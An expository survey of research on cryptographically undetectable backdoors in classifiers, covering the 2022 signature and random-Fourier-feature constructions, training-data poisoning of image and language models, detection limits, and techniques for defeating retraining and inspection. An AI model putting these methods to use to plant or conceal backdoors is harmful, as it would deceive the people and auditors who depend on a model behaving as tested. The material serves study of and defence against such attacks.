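# Undetectable backdoors in classifiers that appear adversarially robust, and added noise as a defence

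## What an undetectable backdoor is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It takes in a loan application, a photograph or an email and returns an answer such as "approve", "panda" or "spam". Most classifiers are now built by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match a large set of examples. A backdoor is a hidden feature of a model that lets whoever planted it dictate the answer on inputs of their choosing, while the model works normally for everyone else. Researchers have built backdoored models since 2017, and detectors for them for nearly as long. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient detector can find some backdoors, provided that standard assumptions of cryptography hold.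 They also proved that averaging the model's answers over copies of the input with random noise added removes the hidden control, but only for changes to the input up to a limited size.

### The untrusted trainer

The 2022 paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the model on applications the firm has never seen and accepts it if it gets enough of them right. A dishonest firm can pass this test with a backdoored model, then charge applicants to tell them how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

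The check fails because it measures average accuracy. Suppose the model misbehaves on one application in a million. A test on 10,000 random applications has about a 99% chance of including none of them, and if it did include one, the error would look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. A backdoor that responds only to a secret pattern can be triggered far more rarely than that, since inputs with the pattern turn up only when somebody makes them.

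*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector. The model is right on 90% of randomly chosen filings, but it passes any fraudulent filing whose address has been respelled in the right way, for instance by shortening "East" to "E". The paper describes a backdoor broadly, as any procedure by which an adversary chooses among the many functions with a given average accuracy to get the behaviour it wants on selected inputs. The buyer can check the average with a few random samples, but the trainer can still choose any function that passes this check.

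### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Honestly trained models already have a weakness that looks a good deal like a backdoor. By 2004 researchers had shown that small edits to a message could carry it past a simple spam filter, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images, and gave such inputs the name "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the shortest change r that makes the model f answer l:

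minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its legal range.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, with changes that people can hardly see.

Random changes to an input do far less damage than adversarial ones. On pictures of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought two of their models to zero accuracy with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable, yet 51% of them were still labelled correctly. They think of adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input will rarely hit. An inspector who tests a model on random variations of real inputs should therefore expect to find very little, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

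The size of a change depends on how it is measured. The ℓ₀ measure counts the coordinates that differ between x and x′, which suits a form with many fields. When the coordinates are bits, this is the Hamming distance. The Euclidean length of the difference, ‖x − x′‖₂, is the usual choice for images. A third common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change in any single coordinate. A classifier is adversarially robust at x, up to size r, if it gives the same answer on every x′ within distance r of x. For models that output a number instead of a category, robustness means that the number does not change sharply.

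No useful classifier is robust against changes of every size, and the limit is lower than one might expect. Suppose inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely, and a classifier answers "yes" on a fraction p of them. A typical input then lies within about √(d·ln(1/p)/2) bit flips of some input with the answer "yes", and the fraction of inputs that lie more than t flips beyond that distance is at most e^(−2t²/d). With a million bits and an even split between "yes" and "no", 99% of inputs are within about 2,100 flips of the other answer, which is around 0.2% of their bits. Majority vote shows where the square root comes from. The number of ones in a random string typically differs from d/2 by only about √d/2, so a few hundred flips out of a million usually change the majority. No evenly split classifier can keep typical inputs more than a constant factor further from its boundary than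 majority vote does.

This √d result holds for all classifiers, including honestly trained ones, but it shows only that the nearby input exists, not how to find it. It also assumes that inputs are evenly spread, which real loan forms and photographs are not.

When a network's weights are random, an adversarial example is also easy to find. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied untrained convolutional networks, the type long used for images, with randomly drawn weights. They proved that a typical input x (one without too many entries near zero) has an adversarial example at Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d. They also proved that, with probability at least 0.95, one can be reached by a single step of gradient descent, which here moves the input in the direction that changes the output fastest. Their proof needs a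 fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. The simplest classifier, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum with random weights w, shows that ‖x‖/√d is essentially the smallest possible distance. The sum has size about ‖x‖, and a step of length s along w changes it by about s√d, so s has to be near ‖x‖/√d to flip the sign.

The earlier √d is a number of coordinates, each of which can change completely, whereas ‖x‖/√d is the Euclidean length of a change that may alter every coordinate slightly. For an input with a million entries of size around 1, that length is about 1, which is very short compared with the input's own length of about 1,000.

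### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The 2022 paper's formal definition, restated in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025), involves three procedures. Train, the honest procedure, takes data and returns a model h. Backdoor takes the same data and returns a model h̃ and a secret backdoor key bk. Activate takes any input x and the key and returns an input x′ within a stated distance of x for which h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x). Because a yes-or-no classifier has only two possible answers, anyone who can change its answer can also choose it.

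The backdoor is undetectable if the outputs of Train and Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable, a notion that cryptographers have used since the 1980s to say what a secure cipher is. Let D be any test that runs in polynomial time and prints 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The requirement is that for every such D

| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1] | ≤ negl(n),

where h comes from Train and h̃ from Backdoor. The left side is the test's advantage. A coin toss has advantage 0 and a perfect detector has advantage 1. The number n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key and, with it, how much work counts as feasible. A quantity is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/nᶜ for every constant c, as 2⁻ⁿ does.

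The inspector may know the Train and Backdoor procedures in full, but not the key or the random choices used to produce this particular model. Seeing more models from the same firm helps little, because the inspector can already generate both kinds by running Train and Backdoor. Seeing t models increases the inspector's advantage by a factor of at most t, so the advantage remains negligible for any polynomial number of models.

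A backdoor that meets this definition barely lowers the model's accuracy, so the bank can't detect it by checking accuracy on held-out data. That check is an efficient test, and if backdoored models scored noticeably worse than honest ones, it would distinguish them and the backdoor would not be undetectable. The definition also rules out detection by any other audit that runs in polynomial time, including audits that nobody has invented yet.

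The guarantee is computational, so it covers only efficient inspectors and holds only as long as its cryptographic assumptions do. An inspector with unlimited time could try every possible key. Vassilev and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they call the 2022 backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that even unlimited computation could not reveal them.

What the inspector gets to see makes two versions of the definition:

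- **Black-box undetectable:** D may submit inputs of its choice and see the answers, and has no other access.
- **White-box undetectable:** D receives the complete description of the model, every weight included.

Here, "white-box" and "black-box" describe the inspector's access to the model, though the security literature often uses them for the attacker's. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the black-box case, no efficient defender can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, since anyone who holds the weights can also run the model. A backdoor can be black-box undetectable without being white-box undetectable, as when an extra block of code triggered by a secret password could pass every test by queries but would be obvious to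 anyone who opened the file.

Christiano and colleagues also distinguish between judging a model without a suspicious input to examine and judging a particular input as it arrives. The undetectability theorems concern the first kind of detection. A bank that holds an altered application has more information than a bank that holds only the model. Noise is a defence used when inputs arrive, and the bank adds it to all of them without deciding whether anything is wrong.

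### Why altered inputs need not give the secret away

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone who lacks the key to make new ones. Without this property, a clerk at the bank who collected a few hundred altered applications from the firm's customers might work out how to alter others and start a rival business.

The obvious way to write this down does not work. One would like to require that nobody without the key can turn an input into a nearby one with a different answer. But ordinary adversarial examples exist and people find them all the time, so hardly any model would qualify. The definition therefore compares two worlds. In the real world an adversary holds the backdoored model and may ask the key-holder to alter up to q inputs of the adversary's choice; the adversary then has to produce an altered input that is not among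 those it received. In the ideal world an adversary holds the model and gets no altered inputs at all. The backdoor is non-replicable if every efficient adversary in the real world has an efficient counterpart in the ideal world with

Pr[success in the real world] ≤ Pr[success in the ideal world] + negl(n).

An attacker can find natural adversarial examples with or without seeing inputs the key-holder has altered, so these examples don't affect the comparison. Seeing the altered inputs must give the attacker no more than a negligible advantage. Ngo and colleagues go through the proof for backdoors built on digital signatures, where producing a new altered input would amount to forging a signature.

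### How a planted backdoor differs from a natural adversarial example

A natural adversarial example and the output of Activate look alike to someone who sees only the result, because each is an input with a small change that alters the classifier's answer. One difference is who can make them. Anyone with the weights can look for adversarial examples using gradient methods, and Vassilev and colleagues report attacks that work without the weights and typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With a planted backdoor, the holder of the key can compute the change directly, while an outsider who wants the same change has to break the cryptography or happen to find a natural weakness.

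The other difference is the size of the change. For geometric reasons, changing about √d coordinates of a typical input can already change a model's answer, so a backdoor that needed changes that large would give its owner little beyond a quick way to find them. In the 2022 paper, the key-holder changes about dᵋ coordinates, where ε can be any positive constant, however small. As d grows from ten thousand to a hundred million, √d grows from 100 to 10,000, while dᵋ with ε = 0.1 grows from about 2.5 to about 6.3. These figures leave out constants, so they show growth rates, not the number of bits changed in an actual attack. An honest model could in principle be robust to changes of that smaller size, so the backdoor takes away robustness the buyer might otherwise have had.

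Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples in what the attacker works on. An attacker looking for an adversarial example takes the model as given and searches for an input close to the original one. In Christiano and colleagues' comparison, planting a backdoor instead requires a model whose outputs are close to the original model's, and the attacker can use all of training to produce it.

### Backdoors made by poisoning the training data

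Earlier backdoors had no proof of undetectability. In the first, BadNets (2017), the attacker stamps a small patch on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained classifier associates the patch with that class and misclassifies any image that carries it. The attacker needs to control only part of the training data, not the training itself.

Defenders responded with several kinds of detector. Some look for poisoned examples in the training set, for instance by clustering the network's internal activations, on the assumption that poisoned images form their own group. Neural Cleanse, an early detector of another kind, searches for a patch that reliably sends images to one class and treats any it finds as the likely trigger. Attackers moved on to triggers that change place from image to image, triggers spread across the whole picture, and "clean-label"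 poisoning that leaves every label correct. As Vassilev and colleagues record, clustering then failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, and searches for a fixed pattern are poorly suited to triggers that have none. A detector that learns from examples of backdoored networks avoids some of these problems, but its maker must first train thousands of networks. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues called the contest an unresolved game of cat-and-mouse. Both sides showed their successes by experiment against the methods of the day, which did not guarantee success against later ones.

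A more recent proof suggests that data poisoning cannot give an attacker the guarantee of undetectability that the 2022 theorem provides. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for identifying triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples produces a model that activates the backdoor only on triggers, then the training procedure has learned the secret rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

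Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When recovering the secret required solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender has already collected labelled examples of triggers, which may be the harder part in practice. It also covers only recovering the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

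The bank's supplier is under no such restriction. It runs the training, picks the random numbers for it and writes the weights it delivers. Kaneko notes that the 2022 constructions introduce their secret through these channels.

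## A proof for any classifier, when the inspector can only query it

A supplier that writes a classifier's weights can also add a step that runs a secret check on each input. If the input passes, the model gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it gives the classifier's normal answer. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this backdoor can be hidden in any classifier, whatever its architecture and training data, from an inspector who can submit inputs and see answers but cannot open the model, such as a bank that rents a model over the internet.

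Inputs must almost never pass the check by accident, or ordinary testing would expose the backdoor. Every input must also have a close neighbour that passes, or the supplier could not serve every customer. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper describes another backdoor a tax office might face, a secret whitelist of favoured people. The whitelist does not meet the second requirement, because it helps only people the supplier had in mind when it built the model.

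### The checksum example

The 2022 paper starts with a simple check. It splits the d coordinates of an input into n groups, adds up the last digits in each group, and records whether the total is odd or even (its parity). The secret is a list of n random bits, one for each group, and an input passes if its parities match the whole list. Any given input matches each secret bit with probability 1/2, so it passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. To make an input pass, the supplier changes one last digit by one in every group whose parity is wrong. That takes at most n changes, and about n/2 on average.

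An inspector who can make only a limited number of queries is very unlikely to detect this backdoor. Until a query passes, every answer is the one the original classifier would give, so the inspector learns only that the inputs tried so far do not pass. The chance that any of q queries passes is at most q·2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100 and a million queries, that is below 10⁻²⁴. The bound needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even for an inspector with unlimited computing time, as long as the number of queries is limited.

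Only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all million-bit strings pass a checksum with 100 groups, but every string is within 100 flips of one that passes, because the checksum spreads the passing strings evenly. For an arbitrary set of the same size, the geometric bound for bit strings guarantees only that a typical string is within about 5,900 flips of the set.

The checksum fails once somebody sees an altered input. A bank clerk who knows the groups can compute the parities of a single altered application and learn the whole secret list. If the groups are secret too, the clerk just needs more examples, because parities are linear equations, which are easy to solve.

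### Digital signatures and one-way functions

Digital signatures solve the clerk problem. The signer uses a private signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits, from a message. Anyone can use the matching public verification key to test whether a signature belongs to a message. In any signature scheme, including the one in NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), only the holder of the private key can sign. The verification key does not help anyone make signatures, so the supplier can put it in the model, where a reader may find it, and keep the signing key as the backdoor key.

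*One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (Rompel, 1990) describes the game that cryptographers use to define the security of signatures. A forger receives the verification key and may ask for signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on any message that the signer did not sign, even gibberish. A scheme is unforgeable if every forger of polynomial size wins with only negligible probability.

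One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. That is, given f(a) for a random a, no efficient algorithm can find an input that f maps to that value, except with negligible probability. Leslie Lamport's scheme uses such a function to sign a single bit. The signer picks two random secrets, a₀ and a₁, and publishes f(a₀) and f(a₁) as the verification key. The signer then reveals a₀ to sign a 0, or a₁ to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to the revealed secret and comparing the result with the published value. A forger who has seen a₀ and wants to sign a 1 must invert f to find an input that it maps to f(a₁).

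Signing an m-bit message takes m such pairs, and the signer can use them only once, because signing a second message would expose both secrets in some of the pairs. Moni Naor and Moti Yung solved this by having the signer sign, along with each message, a fresh set of published values for the next one. That set is too long to sign directly, so the signer signs a short hash of it. It must be hard to find a second input with the same hash as one fixed in advance. Naor and Yung built hash functions with this property from one-way permutations, which never send two inputs to the same value, and Rompel built them from any one-way function. Katz and Koo say in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions* (2005) that Rompel's published argument contained a number of errors, and they wrote out what was, as far as they knew, the first complete proof.

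Secure signature schemes require one-way functions, so no weaker assumption would be enough. Rompel gives a short proof based on the function that turns the random bits used in key generation into a public key. Anyone who could invert this function would get a working signing key and could forge signatures on any message. So if a scheme is secure, this function is one-way.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. In practice, people rely on particular candidates. NIST's hash-based signatures, for example, depend on the presumed difficulty of inverting hash functions and on several related properties. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include the hash-based signatures.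 A break in one signature scheme would undermine backdoors built on it, but the 2022 theorem would still hold as long as some one-way function exists.

### Theorem 5.4 and why it holds

By Theorem 5.4 of the 2022 paper, if one-way functions exist, then every training procedure Train has a matching Backdoor and Activate whose backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Backdoor runs Train to get an honest model h, and generates a pair of keys. The model it delivers, h̃, treats each input x as a message with a signature attached. The signature occupies the least significant digits of certain coordinates, and everything else is the message. If the signature is valid, h̃ outputs the answer the key-holder wants; otherwise it outputs h(x). Activate signs the message part of x and writes the signature into the reserved digits. Researchers have since built image classifiers with similar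 backdoors.

Steering an input relies mainly on the fact that genuine signatures verify. The key-holder can sign any message, so Activate works on any input, and it changes no more coordinates than the signature has bits. The length of a signature grows as a polynomial in the security parameter n. If n is a small enough power of d, the signature has fewer than dᵋ bits, and a probability that is negligible in n is still negligible in d. Unforgeability is needed only so that the unaltered x almost always gets its honest answer, which the altered version then reverses. If ordinary loan applications carried valid signatures with more than negligible probability, a forger could succeed by drawing applications at random.

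Unforgeability does most of its work against the inspector with queries. Suppose an inspector D can tell h̃ from h. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature, so D sees exactly the same answers from both until it submits an input that has one. Therefore

| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1] | ≤ Pr[some query of D carries a valid signature].

Anyone can turn such an inspector into a forger. The forger receives a verification key, runs Train, and assembles h̃, a step that needs no signing key. It then lets D query this model and checks each query for a valid signature. The first one it finds is a forgery, obtained without requesting any signatures. If the right-hand side were more than negligible, the signature scheme would be insecure.

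This argument still works if D knows the verification key, which an inspector who can only query the model does not. A checksum is enough to hide the backdoor from that inspector, as shown earlier. The supplier needs signatures because of people who see altered inputs or open the model.

The clerk who collects altered applications is in the same position as someone trying to forge a signature. Each altered application contains a message and its signature, and the clerk can choose the messages by sending in customers. Suppose the clerk then makes a new application that reverses the model's answer. If it carries a valid signature, the clerk has forged one. Otherwise, it is an ordinary adversarial example of h, which the clerk could have found without seeing any altered applications.

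That last step needs an argument, because the definition of non-replicable requires a counterpart who sees no altered inputs and succeeds about as often as the clerk. The counterpart can generate a new pair of keys, swap the new verification key into the model, and sign whatever the clerk would have asked the supplier to sign. The two situations look the same to the clerk because both pairs of keys come from the same generator. Any unsigned adversarial example the clerk finds for the modified model also works on the supplier's, because the two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature under one key or the other.

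A bank would also want to stop the clerk from resubmitting an altered application unchanged, but the guarantee does not cover this because the definition counts only new altered applications. Rompel's game does not count a second signature on an already signed message as a forgery, but the clerk could use one to make a new altered input. The proof therefore needs a slightly stronger kind of signature, which can also be built from one-way functions.

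### A robust classifier with adversarial examples everywhere

The theorem holds for every training procedure, including one designed to produce robust models. Suppose Train returns a model h that gives the same answer everywhere within distance r of typical inputs, and suppose that writing a signature into an input moves it by less than r. The supplier's h̃ then has an adversarial example within distance r of each of those inputs, but nobody without the signing key can find one efficiently. Because h does not change its answer anywhere in that neighbourhood, an input there that changes h̃'s answer must carry a valid signature, and anyone who finds one without the signing key has forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help, because forging is hard even for someone who has the verification key.

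Researchers commonly measure robustness by running strong attacks on a model and counting the inputs on which the attacks fail. By that measure, h̃ and h have negligibly different scores, even though h is robust around typical inputs and h̃ isn't robust around any of them. Failed attacks show that the attacker couldn't find an adversarial example, but they are much weaker evidence that none exists, and they are no evidence of that when the model comes from a supplier of this kind.

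Earlier work on adversarial examples had used computational hardness for other purposes. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg and colleagues used it to protect a model. They constructed a learning task in which genuine inputs come with digital signatures, which the classifier uses to detect tampering. An attacker with unlimited time could forge a signature and fool the classifier with a small change, but an efficient attacker cannot. As with h̃, adversarial examples exist, but finding one requires a forgery. In Garg and colleagues' task, the source of the genuine inputs holds the signing key, so a valid signature shows that nobody has tampered with an input. In the 2022 construction the attacker holds the key, and a valid signature is the mark of tampering. The protective use also requires signed inputs, and few of the inputs that people want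 to classify arrive with a signature.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task in which the learner faces the hard problem. An accurate, simple linear classifier can be learned in polynomial time, and a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to learn a classifier that resists large changes to its input. But an algorithm that uses only statistical averages over the data, as most known learning algorithms do, needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that resists even small changes. Christiano and colleagues cite both this paper and Garg's as finding that defence is statistically possible but computationally hard. That describes Bubeck's task but not Garg's, in which the attack is possible in principle but computationally hard.

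Bubeck and colleagues also listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, computing one takes too long, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. None of these applies to a buyer who receives h̃, because training produced a robust classifier and the supplier delivered a different one.

### What a reader of the model could find

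Theorem 5.4 does not protect the supplier from an inspector who looks inside the model and may see the added block. The block checks a signature through a long, exact calculation on digits that barely matter for the classification, and ordinary training does not produce anything like it. The model may also be bigger than anything Train would return.

A bank that found the check could delete it and keep h. It could also leave the check in place and use the verification key to recognise altered applications, including those already in its archive. Kaneko argues that a defender needs the rule that recognises triggers, because blocking them one at a time fails against an attacker who can always make more. Here, the model contains that rule. The signatures might also serve as evidence. According to NIST, the recipient of signed data can use the signature to show a third party who signed it. A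 supplier would struggle to explain valid signatures under a key built into its own product. To prevent this, the supplier would have to hide the check, for instance by obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that readers cannot understand how it works.

A buyer might also hope to remove a backdoor by training the model further on its own data. The usual method is gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The 2022 paper proves that any yes-or-no neural network can be rewritten so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rewritten network is larger by a constant factor and gives the same answer on every input, but its gradient is zero at every weight, whatever the measure of error. This works because copies of the original network vote on the answer, so a small change to any one weight cannot change the result. The theorem does not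 cover other kinds of retraining or editing, such as adding noise to the weights, pruning some of them, or replacing layers and training new ones. It also does not cover gradient descent with weight decay, a routine addition that shrinks all weights at each step. The rewriting is not hidden either, since a buyer who runs one training step and finds that no weight has moved has good reason to be suspicious.

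The buyer could also train a new model from scratch on the delivered model's answers to ordinary inputs. Without the signing key, the buyer will almost certainly never submit a signed input, so the answers will be the ones h would have given. The new model therefore won't inherit the backdoor, for the same reason that queries can't detect it, though it may have natural adversarial examples of its own.

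## Proofs for an inspector who can read the weights

The signature backdoor works with any training procedure, but an inspector who can read the model's weights can find it. No backdoor can both work with every training procedure and stay hidden from such an inspector. If Train makes no random choices, the same data always produce the same model, so an inspector who has the data can run Train again and compare the weights. Any difference would mean that the supplier tampered with the model. To hide a backdoor from this inspector, a supplier needs a training procedure that makes random choices, so that there are many honest models the backdoored one could resemble.

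In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues planted white-box undetectable backdoors in two kinds of random-feature network. The honest procedure draws the first layer of weights at random, leaves it fixed, and trains only the last layer. A dishonest supplier trains the last layer in the same way, on the data the client specified, but draws the random numbers from a different distribution. The supplier could even prove to the client that it ran the right program on the right data. An inspector who sees the training data, all the weights and the random numbers still has no efficient way to tell that the numbers came from the wrong distribution.

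### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features are a shortcut for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. A function called the kernel measures the similarity, and a common choice, the Gaussian kernel, falls off with distance in the shape of a bell curve. Comparing each input with every training example is slow when there are many of them. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that a linear rule over enough random waves gives nearly the same results at much lower cost. Each wave is a feature of the form

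φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. The vector g sets the direction and frequency of the wave, and b, the phase, sets where its peaks fall. The classifier adds up m such features and reports the sign of the total:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x)).

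Training chooses only the weights w. The 2022 theorem holds for any method of choosing them, including methods designed to make linear classifiers robust. To approximate the kernel to within ε, the network needs on the order of d/ε² features, times a logarithmic factor. In an honestly trained network, an inspector finds a first layer of m × d numbers that follow a bell curve and have no individual meaning.

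### How the key reverses every feature

The dishonest supplier picks a secret vector, the backdoor key bk, and draws each g from a distribution that looks normal, except that ⟨g, bk⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. The vectors g therefore lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, while remaining normally distributed in the directions at right angles to it. Researchers call this shape "Gaussian pancakes".

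To alter an input, Activate adds the key to it. If ⟨g, bk⟩ = j + ½ for a whole number j, the feature becomes

cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + (2j + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Adding the same key to any input shifts every wave by an odd number of half periods, so all m features change sign. Their weighted sum then changes sign too, whatever the weights are, so the supplier can leave the last layer to an honest training routine.

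By Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper, the supplier can choose any whole number c and get a key that changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has Euclidean length 2d^(1/(2c)), where d is the total number of coordinates. For a million coordinates and c = 3, the key changes at most 100 coordinates and has length 20. These formulas have no hidden constants, but the accompanying undetectability result concerns the limit as d grows.

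The theorem also needs a margin, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training gives every valid input a sum of size at least 1/mᵃ, for some constant a. The layers have some thickness, so each feature reverses only up to a small error, which the supplier can make smaller than any chosen power of 1/d. If the weights w have length 1, these errors can shift the sum by at most √m times the error in a single feature. An input whose sum was closer to zero than that might keep its old answer.

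That assumption cannot hold at every point of a continuous space, because the sum varies smoothly with the input and passes through zero on any path from a "yes" to a "no". The assumption can hold on a set of valid inputs with gaps between them, and if it holds for only some inputs, the theorem covers those. The paper calls the assumption ironic because the inputs it excludes are the easiest ones to flip. Any standard search for adversarial examples can flip an input that close to the boundary, and the supplier could use one.

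### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The obvious way to look for the layers is to project all the vectors g onto some direction and plot the results. With a key of 100 coordinates and length 20, the layers are 1/20 of a standard deviation apart. The plot shows sharp stripes along the key's direction, but a smooth bell curve along any direction more than about 1/20 of a radian (roughly three degrees) away, because randomness from the other directions blurs the stripes. In 100 dimensions, nearly all directions are close to 90 degrees from the key, so trying directions at random has almost no chance of finding it. Spectral methods, which are among the standard detectors of poisoned data, also fail because they look for directions of unusual variance, and the averages, variances and correlations of the weights match those of an honest network almost exactly.

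These two methods fail, but a better one might exist. To rule out every efficient method, the proof shows that any efficient detector could be used to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). CLWE is based on Learning With Errors (LWE), which asks for the solution of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Schoolbook elimination would solve the equations quickly if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them, and much of modern cryptography relies on this difficulty.

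In the continuous version, a solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of standard normal numbers. In one case z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other case

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret direction, γ is a known scale, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to say which case it is in.

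Suppose an inspector D can tell backdoored Fourier networks from honest ones. Given a batch of vectors that are either normal or layered, anyone without the key can use them as the first layer of a network, draw the phases, train the last layer in the usual way, and give the result to D. D then receives exactly what Train would have produced if the vectors are normal, and exactly what Backdoor would have produced if they are layered. D's output therefore distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage that D has on the networks.

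Anyone who can tell the vectors apart can in turn solve CLWE. The reduction keeps, in effect, only the pairs (y, z) where z is close to ½. If z has nothing to do with y, the vectors it keeps are ordinary normal draws. If z follows the secret equation, then γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer for every y it keeps, so these vectors are layered and γs is the key. To get a key with few nonzero coordinates, the reduction scatters the entries of y over random positions in a longer vector and fills the other positions with fresh normal draws.

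Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, supplied the last link. They proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices. A lattice is the grid of points that one reaches by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. In two dimensions it is easy to find the shortest step between grid points. In hundreds of dimensions, with a badly chosen basis, it appears to be very hard. The 2022 theorem assumes that efficient quantum algorithms fail on at least one of two tasks:

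- Deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than that length by a polynomial factor.
- Finding n independent lattice vectors, each within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

The assumption is that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. An inspector who could break the backdoor on randomly generated networks would have a method that also solves these problems for the hardest lattices of the relevant size. This guarantee is the main reason cryptographers trust lattice problems, and most other problems that are hard on average lack it.

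The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of coordinates in the key, not in the input. The padding step adds only noise, so the proof shows that detection is as hard as CLWE in d^(1/c) dimensions. For any fixed c, this is still infeasible as d grows. But for a network of a given size, a key that uses fewer coordinates has a weaker guarantee. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the mechanism with ordinary numerical software but did not attempt to reproduce the lattice reduction.

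### One altered input reveals the key

Activate always adds the same vector, so anyone who has both an altered input and its original can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "highly replicable" for this reason. A customer who pays the supplier to alter one loan application can then alter everybody else's. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

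A bank that gets the key from one customer can also detect the supplier's backdoor by computing ⟨g, bk⟩ for every feature in the model. In an honest network, the fractional parts would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about one in fifty within 0.01 of ½. If all of several thousand features fall within that range, chance can't explain it. White-box undetectability holds against an inspector who has only the model and the training data, but no longer holds once the inspector also has one pair of applications.

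### A version for ReLU networks

An appendix to the 2022 paper gives a similar construction for a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output ⟨g, x⟩ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier averages m such units and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The supplier draws the vectors g with slightly more variance along a secret direction ν, which has only a few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple of ν to an input spreads out the values ⟨g, x⟩, which raises the average ReLU output and pushes the answer to "yes". The supplier cannot use ν to turn a "yes" into a "no". Detecting the extra variance is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is hard for suitable parameters. This version is not optimised, and even without the backdoor, the network is a poor classifier, because the average of many random ReLUs is close to the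 length of the input divided by √(2π), so anyone can get a "yes" by making the input longer.

### Natural adversarial examples in the same networks

The Fourier construction has a more serious problem of the same kind. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not compare the key-holder with an attacker who has no key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that such an attacker can efficiently do better than the key-holder in the Fourier network. In their terms, the backdoor's strength, a ratio comparing what the two can achieve, is less than one.

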